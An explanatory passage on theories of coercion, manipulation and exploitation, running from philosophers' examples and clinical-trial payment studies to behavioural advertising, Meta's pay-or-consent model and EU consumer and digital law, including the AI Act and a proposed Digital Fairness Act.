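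Zimmerman was writing about a dispute over whether wage workers are coerced. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had argued that workers without capital are coerced because they have no choice about whether to sell their labour. Nozick replied that even a worker who must work or starve works voluntarily, provided that everyone else has acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman objected that this turns a question about freedom into a question about justice. We would first have to decide whether capitalism violates anyone's rights, and once we had decided that, it would hardly matter whether we also called it coercive.

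To show what prevention adds, Zimmerman describes an island with two factories that both offer much worse jobs than the mainland. The owner of the first factory kidnaps a man, leaves him on the island's beach, and returns the next day to offer him a job. In another version, the owner of the second factory finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job. In both versions, the man will starve if he refuses. Zimmerman thinks only the first owner coerces him, because only the first owner kept him from looking for work on the mainland.

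This suggests that the quadrant should instead compare the target's options with those they would have had if the agent had never interfered. The slave would have been free and the kidnapped man would have been on the mainland, so both are victims of coercion. The private pharmacist's customer would still have needed the medicine, so by this test the customer is not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute about coercive offers may be mostly verbal, because we could say that the kidnapping is coercive and the job offer merely follows it. On the quadrant, it seems better to judge the two acts together. If we classified them separately, the kidnapper could turn coercion into persuasion by waiting a night before he mentioned the job.

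The corrupt pharmacist is a harder case for Zimmerman. Both the corrupt pharmacist and the private one keep the medicine locked up until the customer pays. If only the corrupt pharmacist is *preventing* the customer from having it, this seems to be because his customer already has a right to it.

Zimmerman considers a similar problem, in which a thief steals a man's car and offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant task. In a second version, the man had stolen the car himself years earlier, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes him the same offer. Zimmerman is unsure whether the owner's offer is coercive, and says we may have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory. Zard could say the same, but an official who used the quadrant would then sometimes have to treat rightful owners and thieves alike.

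Intentions can also affect whether an offer is coercive. In another of Zimmerman's examples, a prosecutor with a strong case charges someone with trafficking heroin, and later offers to accept a guilty plea to possession in return for evidence. A second prosecutor has a weak case, but brings the same charge to frighten the defendant into the same deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second offer is coercive. It could also be manipulation on the quadrant, since the second prosecutor hides how weak the case is.

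Feinberg argues that an offer can be coercive even if the person making it didn't cause the target's difficulties. In his best-known example, a millionaire offers to pay for treatment that will save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. He didn't cause the child's illness or her poverty. Feinberg calls the offer coercive because the millionaire arranges her options so that she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable.

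Most people will agree that the millionaire treats her appallingly. But if offering someone the only way to avoid a disaster were enough for coercion, the private pharmacist would be a coercer too. The most striking difference between them is what they ask for in return. That difference makes the millionaire's offer clearly exploitative, but it doesn't show that the offer is coercive.

### Exploitation and rescue

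Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, for example by using their desperation to get terms that are grossly unfavourable to them. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a rescuer offers to save a drowning man in return for his life savings, although the rescue would be easy. In another version, the rescuer is the one who threw the man into the water. Zimmerman thinks that the promise to pay is probably void in both versions, but that only the rescuer who threw the man in coerces him.

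Zimmerman also regards the offer as coercive if the rescuer doesn't push the man but secretly removes the lifejacket from his boat beforehand, knowing that he can't swim. Similarly, he thinks a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an outrageous price coerces his customers. If the trader charges the same price because an accident has destroyed everyone else's penicillin, Zimmerman thinks he only exploits them.

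Joan McGregor argues that it doesn't matter how the stronger party got its power. On her view, the stronger party coerces the weaker one if it takes advantage of its superior bargaining power when the weaker party depends on it to avoid a serious harm. This would make the passing rescuer a coercer as well, since the man in the water will drown if he refuses either rescuer.

Still, it makes sense to distinguish exploitation from coercion, because better terms can end exploitation but not coercion. The owner of the second factory could stop exploiting the stranded man by offering him a fair wage. But even if the kidnapper paid him generously, the man would still be on the island against his will.

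The quadrant has no box for exploitation and doesn't need one, because its axes describe how an influence works, and exploitation is about whether the terms are fair. The passing rescuer uses an incentive and also exploits the drowning man. "Persuasion" is a very mild word for this, but Zard doesn't intend it as praise.

The same distinction helps with offers to poor people. In another of Garnett's examples, someone in extreme poverty accepts $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price, from a buyer who isn't directly responsible for the poverty. If the buyer had offered $200,000 instead, refusing would still leave the seller just as poor. So if that poverty is unacceptable, the seller has no acceptable alternative to either offer. Read literally, the quadrant would classify both offers as coercion, along with the offer of a well-paid job. If the test is whether the buyer took away any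 of the seller's options, neither offer is coercion, though the first is probably exploitation.

Garnett accepts Wertheimer's approach for judging whether someone has acted wrongly or whether an agreement is binding. But he argues that people also use "coercion" to mean being subject to someone else's will, which is bad for a person. In that sense, the kidney seller can be coerced even though the buyer has violated nobody's rights. So can a driver who stays sober only because of a fair legal penalty. This example fits Zardiashvili's view that legitimate authorities coerce people too.

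### Physical force

Ruth could hire two men to carry Daniel out of the flat instead of threatening him. Kiener calls this physical coercion, as opposed to volitional coercion, which works through the victim's decision to comply. Nozick discussed only volitional coercion, and many later philosophers followed him. Earlier writers on law and politics generally treated force as more central to coercion, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas wrote in 1966 that imprisonment was the paradigm of coercion.

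Going by the quadrant's two questions, this would naturally count as coercion, because the men have removed the option of staying and left Daniel no alternative. But Zardiashvili says that the target of coercion consciously weighs the options and decides, and Daniel decides nothing while the men are carrying him. If they carried him while he was asleep, the influence wouldn't be open either.

Changing the locks is easier to classify. Daniel can't get into the flat, but he still decides where to go, so Ruth has influenced his behaviour by removing an option. When the men carry him down the stairs, they move his body without getting him to do anything. We could reasonably count carrying him out as coercion in law and still leave it off a chart of ways to influence decisions.

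People often combine force with threats. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, prisons hold people with walls and also with penalties for trying to escape. The quadrant covers threats like these penalties better than it covers physical force.

### Do large payments override judgment?

*Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (Halpern, Volpp and colleagues, 2021) tested for undue inducement among patients deciding whether to join one of two real clinical trials. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other studied a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each patient one of three payments.

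| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | 21.8% agreed | 35.9% agreed for $200 | 47.1% agreed for $500 |
| Walking (642 people) | 45.4% agreed | 48.1% agreed for $100 | 43.0% agreed for $300 |

In the smoking trial, payment clearly made people more likely to agree. By the same calculation as for the dark patterns, at least 54% of the people who agreed for $500 did so because of the money. But 53% of those offered $500 still said no, so most people could resist it. In the walking trial, payment had no significant effect.

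If money clouded people's judgment, perceived risk should matter less to their decisions as the payment rose. Halpern and colleagues had patients rate the risk on a ten-point scale and found no evidence in either trial that it mattered less at higher payments. An odds ratio above 1 would have suggested clouded judgment, and the upper confidence limits in the two trials were 1.15 and 0.99. The researchers also found no evidence that the payments influenced people with lower incomes more.

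The size of the payment did not significantly affect how long patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form, how risky they thought the trial was, how well they understood it, or how coerced they felt. This fits Ambuehl's finding that higher payments changed which information people looked for without making their decisions worse overall.

In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) accept that payments don't seem to distort people's view of the risks, but they think a large payment could still undermine a voluntary choice. Suppose a woman fully understands the risks, distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but can't bring herself to turn down the money. Al and colleagues say the payment controls her if she wants to resist it but can't.

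This is the second sense of "irresistible", which is a real possibility. The quadrant's definition of "no choice" covers it, since the woman has an acceptable alternative but can't choose it. Her reluctance alone wouldn't show this, because plenty of people go to work only for the money and would rather stay in bed. Al and colleagues suggest looking for people who feel alienated from their decision when they think about how they made it, and propose higher rates of regret and dropout as indirect signs of alienation.

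They also suggest limiting incentives to €100, not counting expenses or compensation for people's time, until there is better evidence. They admit that researchers know little about how payments affect voluntariness. The smoking trial gives some reason to think the limit is too low, since most people turned down much more than that and larger payments didn't make patients feel significantly more coerced. But these results are averages, and a few patients could have felt unable to refuse without changing them much.

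Al and colleagues also worry that large payments would place the burdens of research mainly on poor people. So far, the evidence from patients doesn't support this. Al and colleagues report that when Jennings and colleagues offered £100 in invitations to five real trials, the offer had the strongest effect on people with middle incomes. In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from Halpern's trials and found that payments were associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. Healthy volunteers may be different, since professional trial participants come mainly from economically disadvantaged groups.

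Researchers have rarely studied the offers that cause the most concern. *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation* (Abdelazeem, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials with 6,253 participants that paid between $2 and $500. One trial took place in Scotland and the rest in the United States.

*Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* (Mongelli, Adamson et al., 2026) found 145 studies of payments to trial participants, only 13 of them in low- and middle-income countries. The largest payment in a real trial was $1,000, spread over five years. The studies also left out healthy volunteers who could not benefit from the treatment, for whom money is often the main reason to take part. So although we know a fair amount about offering American patients a few hundred dollars, we know very little about offering a destitute person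 a life-changing sum.

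## What the classification settles in ethics and in consumer law

The quadrant does not work as a moral rule that permits both kinds of persuasion and forbids coercion and manipulation. That rule fits Ruth's four ways of getting Daniel to move out, but every box of the quadrant contains other cases where it fails.

### Right and wrong in every box

Suppose Daniel hasn't paid rent for a year, and a court orders him to leave after a fair hearing. If he stays, bailiffs will remove him. He has no acceptable alternative to leaving, so the order coerces him, as Ruth's threat did. Zardiashvili says the moral and legal validity of coercion depends on the context. The court has authority, it has heard Daniel's side, and he owes the money, but the quadrant's classification doesn't depend on any of this.

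Deception can be justified too. Suppose a kidnapper rings a mother and asks where her son is. The boy is upstairs, but she says he is at his grandmother's, and the kidnapper drives to the wrong town. Her lie counts as manipulation on the quadrant. Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is, but few people agree with him.

Offering an incentive can be wrong. Suppose a builder openly offers a safety inspector £5,000 to approve a dangerous balcony. She can easily refuse, so this is persuasion with incentives, but it is also a bribe. The builder mainly wrongs the people who will stand on the balcony, and the quadrant leaves them out because it covers only the agent and the target. Even making an honest argument can be wrong, for example if someone uses accurate figures to convince a friend that robbing his employer would pay.

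Classifying an influence helps us decide what to ask about it. If it is coercion, we can ask whether the agent had the authority to use it and whether the penalty was proportionate. If it is manipulation, we can ask why the agent had to hide something. A teacher who brings cake to class doesn't normally owe anyone a justification, but a teacher who invents an attendance policy does.

### Whether hidden influence wrongs people it helps

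One explanation for this difference is that manipulation interferes with autonomy. People are entitled to run their own lives, even if they do it badly. Someone who hides an influence from them prevents them from weighing it, and so wrongs them whatever they decide.

The autonomy argument explains why a good result doesn't always excuse manipulation. The patient in Barnhill's example might be glad he took his heart medicine and still resent the nurse when he learns why the nurse flirted with him. On that argument, he can reasonably complain about how the nurse treated him without claiming that it harmed him.

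But the argument doesn't show that manipulation is always wrong. The kidnapper isn't entitled to decide freely whether to take somebody's child, so it's hard to see what the mother has deprived him of. People can also agree to hidden influence in advance, as when someone asks a friend to plan a surprise.

Zardiashvili denies that exploiting vulnerability, covertly or openly, is always morally wrong. The example is the toastmaster at a Georgian feast, who uses exploitative practices to keep the guests entertained "whether they want it or not". Guests who know the custom and choose to come have arguably accepted these practices, but a guest who wants to stop drinking has not.

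There are three main positions on how wrong manipulation is:

- It is always wrong, whatever the consequences.
- It is always wrong in one respect, but other considerations can outweigh this.
- It is usually wrong, but in some cases there is nothing wrong with it at all.

The mother's lie counts heavily against the first position. The other two allow her to lie but differ on whether she has anything to regret. On the second, manipulation always wrongs its target, so she owes the kidnapper at least an explanation once her son is safe. That seems absurd, which supports the third position. The second fits the nurse's case better, because the nurse had a good reason to flirt but probably does owe the patient an explanation.

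Zardiashvili also suggests a different explanation of when exploitation is wrong. On this view, people have dignity because they are vulnerable like plants, not fragile like gemstones, and can grow in response to stress they can endure. Someone who puts them under unendurable stress exploits their vulnerability and takes away their dignity. This would explain why a toastmaster's teasing is usually harmless and why taking advantage of someone's grief is much worse. The explanation works less well for Clara, whose friends secretly arranged for her to read about the calories in alcohol. She felt no stress, so if they wronged her, it must have been in some other way.

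### How behavioural advertising works

Zard built the quadrant to analyse online behavioural advertising, which uses records of people's behaviour to decide which advertisements to show them. Contextual advertising depends instead on what people are reading, so a company that sells running shoes might advertise beside an article about marathons. With behavioural advertising, the company pays to reach people whose searches, purchases or scrolling suggest they might want running shoes, whatever they are reading.

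Retailers used similar methods before they moved online. Zard describes how the American chain Target studied the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant. It used the results to give other customers a "pregnancy prediction" score, and sent booklets about nappies to the homes of those it judged pregnant.

Websites funded by behavioural advertising earn more if visitors stay longer and give up more data. Zard lists 19 manipulative practices for obtaining people's attention, time and data. They include calling a service "free" without making it clear that people provide their data in exchange, making an account easy to open but difficult to close, and using endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

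Many of the other practices appear in cookie banners. Zard classifies several designs as follows:

| Design | Classification |
|---|---|
| The site has already ticked the box for consent | Coercive |
| The site has no simple way to withdraw consent | Highly coercive |
| "Accept all" is larger or more prominently coloured than "Reject all" | Highly manipulative |
| An unnecessary "Know more" button acts as a decoy | Highly manipulative |
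| The site asks again on every visit after a refusal | Highly manipulative |
| Visitors seem to have to refuse the same processing twice, on two legal grounds | Extremely manipulative |

Some of these classifications need defending. Anyone can see that one button is larger than another, so if the design manipulates visitors, it must hide the effect of the button's size on them. Repeated requests are also visible, but visitors may not know that the banner keeps coming back because the site rarely records a refusal, while it stores an acceptance for years.

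The ticked box is hard to classify as coercion, since one click unticks it. It could be manipulation if the site expects visitors not to notice the tick. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't have to choose between these labels when it ruled against ticked boxes in Planet49 (2019). It held that consent requires an active step, and that leaving a box ticked doesn't count.

### Advertisements that fit the person

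Zard lists another 17 manipulative practices for personalising advertisements. The first seven are "highly manipulative" because they hide something about the advertisement:

- that it is an advertisement
- that someone paid for its place in a list of search results
- that it is personalised
- the criteria used to personalise it
- who the advertiser is
- which companies helped to deliver it
- which companies shared data about the person who sees it

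The other ten are "extremely manipulative" because of what or whom they target. Some target people's personality traits, moods, religious beliefs or personal hardships, such as a divorce or an illness. Others target children, elderly people or people who started using the internet late in life.

Advertisers can also target a single person. John Jones had decided to leave the Mormon Church after reading about its controversies, but couldn't get his wife and relatives to read the same information. So he targeted advertisements at his wife, friends and wider community. Like Clara's friends, he hid his involvement. Even if everything in the advertisements was true, his wife might have read them differently if she had known he was behind them.

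In other cases, nobody may know what the advertisement exploits. An algorithm might find that certain people scroll through pages in a similar way and label them as interested in self-help books, when the trait they share might be anxiety. Zard thinks targeting such a group is extremely manipulative, but admits it may be technologically impossible to disclose what the algorithm has implicitly inferred.

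A company that never asks what its algorithm has found can still manipulate people under the definition in Zard's article, but it may not be able to under the one in Zard's thesis, if that definition requires actual awareness.

The list also seems to expect too much disclosure. A shopper might know that an advertisement is personalised, who paid for it and which of her searches prompted it, but not which company ran the auction for the advertising space. Zard would still call the practice highly manipulative. The auction company's name would probably not help most shoppers judge a pair of shoes, but she might well reconsider if she learned that the advertiser had chosen her because she seemed depressed. Zard treats both omissions as highly manipulative or worse, which makes it harder to tell which one a regulator should tackle first.

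### Three sources and four levels of vulnerability

Zard measures how manipulative a practice is by how likely it is to exploit a vulnerability. That likelihood depends on how closely the agent tailors the influence to the target and how vulnerable the target already is.

Vulnerability has three sources in this theory. Intrinsic vulnerability comes from the person, through biases that everyone shares and traits such as age or a mental disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as losing a job. Relational vulnerability comes from an unequal relationship, such as a patient's with a carer or a consumer's with a large company.

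Laws have often labelled certain groups, such as children, as vulnerable and treated everyone else as not vulnerable. Zardiashvili instead follows Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as a set of layers. Everyone has at least one layer, and each further layer raises the level. For example, Grace is a healthy adult whose level changes with her circumstances:

| Grace's circumstances | Layer added | Level |
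|---|---|---|
| She is in a shop on an ordinary day | Ordinary human biases | Ordinary vulnerability |
| She is shopping online | Being online | Vulnerability |
| Her husband has recently died | Bereavement | Heightened vulnerability |
| She also depends on the website to keep in touch with friends | Unequal relationship with the company | Extreme vulnerability |

The table shows vulnerabilities that group labels miss. Grace doesn't belong to any group that the law has traditionally considered vulnerable, but a company that targets widows in the first month after their loss could easily take advantage of her.

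However, counting layers is a crude way to measure vulnerability. A severe mental illness and a bad day at work could each count as one layer. Some layers may also be irrelevant to the decision. For example, someone with diabetes is not especially likely to overpay for a sofa. Zardiashvili accepts that some traits become vulnerabilities only in particular circumstances, and that vulnerability may be impossible to measure precisely. The levels are therefore more useful as a reminder of what to look for than as a score.

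Zard uses these ideas to place influences on a spectrum that also includes open influence. In *The Godfather*, Vito Corleone has the head of a man's favourite horse placed in the man's bed. The threat is closely tailored to its target, but it is coercion because the man understands what is happening. Zardiashvili calls manipulation and coercion forms of exploitation. The term is used without moral judgment and means that the agent uses a vulnerability for their own ends.

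The spectrum adds some of the degrees that the quadrant lacks, but it doesn't measure how much choice someone loses. One practice could be very likely to manipulate people into paying slightly too much for popcorn, while another could rarely work but lead a few people to hand over their savings. The first could rank as more manipulative on the spectrum. A regulator would also want to know how much harm each practice does.

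### Consent to tracking or pay

In November 2023, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice. They could pay for an ad-free subscription, which cost €9.99 a month on the web, or continue without paying if they agreed to let Meta use their data for personalised advertising.

Leila uses Instagram and wants neither to pay nor to be tracked. Whether Meta's proposal coerces her depends partly on the baseline, as it did for the pharmacists who demanded $50 for medicine:

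| Baseline | Effect of Meta's proposal | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What happened before: free use with tracking | Leila gains a way to pay to avoid tracking | An ordinary offer |
| Leila is entitled not to be tracked, but not to free use of Instagram | She can pay, consent or leave | The private pharmacist |
| Leila is entitled to free use without personalised advertising | She must pay for something she should get for nothing | The corrupt pharmacist |

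This is a problem for a regulator who hopes the quadrant will show what the law should require. The regulator must already know what Leila is entitled to in order to choose between the last two rows.

Zard's question about acceptable alternatives avoids some of this difficulty. If a news website made the same proposal, Leila could probably read the news elsewhere. It is harder to leave Instagram if her friends and customers are all there. Zard therefore thinks a company that controls access to an important service can coerce people in this way unless it gives them a free third option. But someone who opens Instagram twice a year can leave without losing much, and someone with a good salary may not mind paying €9.99. For them, not having to pay is an incentive to consent.

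The proposal could also be manipulative. In July 2024, a network of national consumer authorities told Meta that calling the version with tracking "free" might be misleading, because Meta makes money from users' data. The authorities were also concerned that Meta had pressed users to choose immediately. On the quadrant, the first complaint is about manipulation and the second is closer to coercion, so the same screen could belong in both categories.

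Meta's best defence was a July 2023 Court of Justice ruling that users who refuse tracking must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta argued that its subscription was such an alternative. But according to *Consent and Data in Social Media*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in April 2024 that people who must either pay or surrender their data have not, in most cases, freely consented. The Board wanted large platforms to offer a free version without behavioural advertising, which they could fund with contextual advertising.

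In November 2024, Meta reduced the price and added a free version with less personalised advertising. The European Commission still fined it €200 million in April 2025 for the months in which users had only the original two options. The Commission relied on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse to let them combine their data. Meta objected that the Commission was forcing it to change its business model. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users a new choice from January 2026 between fully personalised advertising and advertising based on less of their data.

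A free third option largely removes the reason to call the proposal coercive, since Leila can now stay on Instagram without paying or agreeing to full tracking. But it helps her only if she can find it and the service is still good enough to use. If Meta hid the option behind several screens or filled it with advertisements she couldn't skip, we would have to ask again whether it was acceptable.

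### Misleading and aggressive practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, has two categories that resemble manipulation and coercion. Misleading practices deceive consumers or leave out information they need. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer.

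| On the quadrant | Closest category in the directive | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Misleading practices | A business can mislead consumers without intending to |
| Coercion | Aggressive practices | Consumers needn't lose every acceptable alternative |
| Persuasion with incentives | Usually lawful | An incentive can be misleading, for example if the discount is false |
| Persuasion with reasons | Usually lawful | The law also tolerates obvious exaggeration |

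The gym's fictional joining fee would be a misleading practice, because it deceives Nadia about a price advantage. A subscription that she can cancel only through a long telephone call is harder to classify on the quadrant, since the call seems an acceptable, if annoying, alternative. It is easier to classify under the directive, which defines a practice as aggressive if it is likely to *significantly impair* the consumer's freedom of choice, and allows authorities to take into account any onerous barriers to ending a contract.

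The directive also doesn't require proof that a particular customer was manipulated. In general, an authority must show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. An experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's is good evidence of this.

In EU consumer law, the "average consumer" is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, the Court of Justice said that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. The company had offered loans and unrelated insurance at the same time. The court held that this practice is not always aggressive, so exploiting a bias doesn't automatically break the law.

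### Manipulation in newer EU laws

Two newer laws use the word "manipulate" or "manipulative". Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that "otherwise" materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The last clause lets a regulator object to a confusing or burdensome design without deciding whether it is manipulation, coercion or neither.

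Article 5 of the AI Act is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. This distinction is close to the hidden-influence theory, but because the ban requires significant harm, it does not cover much of what Zard calls manipulation.

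Regulators can also object to designs that people fully understand. In July 2026, the EU preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act because their design encourages addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. The features included infinite scrolling and autoplay videos, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). Zard classifies both as highly manipulative. Yet most users know that the feed has no end, and some keep scrolling although they want to stop. Their difficulty is more like that of Gorin's recovering alcoholic.

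On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add new rules for online businesses. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but say parts of the text need clarification or substantive improvement.

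EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design from online platforms to every business with an online interface. It would also list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to the list. With a list, officials would not have to classify each design from first principles. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product is almost sold out. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

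The proposal also moves some way towards layered vulnerability. The current directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new wording would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, which could include Grace's bereavement. Zardiashvili goes further, holding that an unequal relationship with a company can also make someone vulnerable.

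The rules on advertising would not go as far. The proposal would ban advertisements based on profiling if the business is reasonably certain that the consumer is a child, or if it uses specially protected data such as data about health, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. This would cover much of what Zard calls identity targeting and some targeting of hardship, but bankruptcy and divorce are not specially protected data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising omits this. The article would therefore stop a company from using Grace's medical records to choose her advertisements, but not necessarily from using her husband's recent death.
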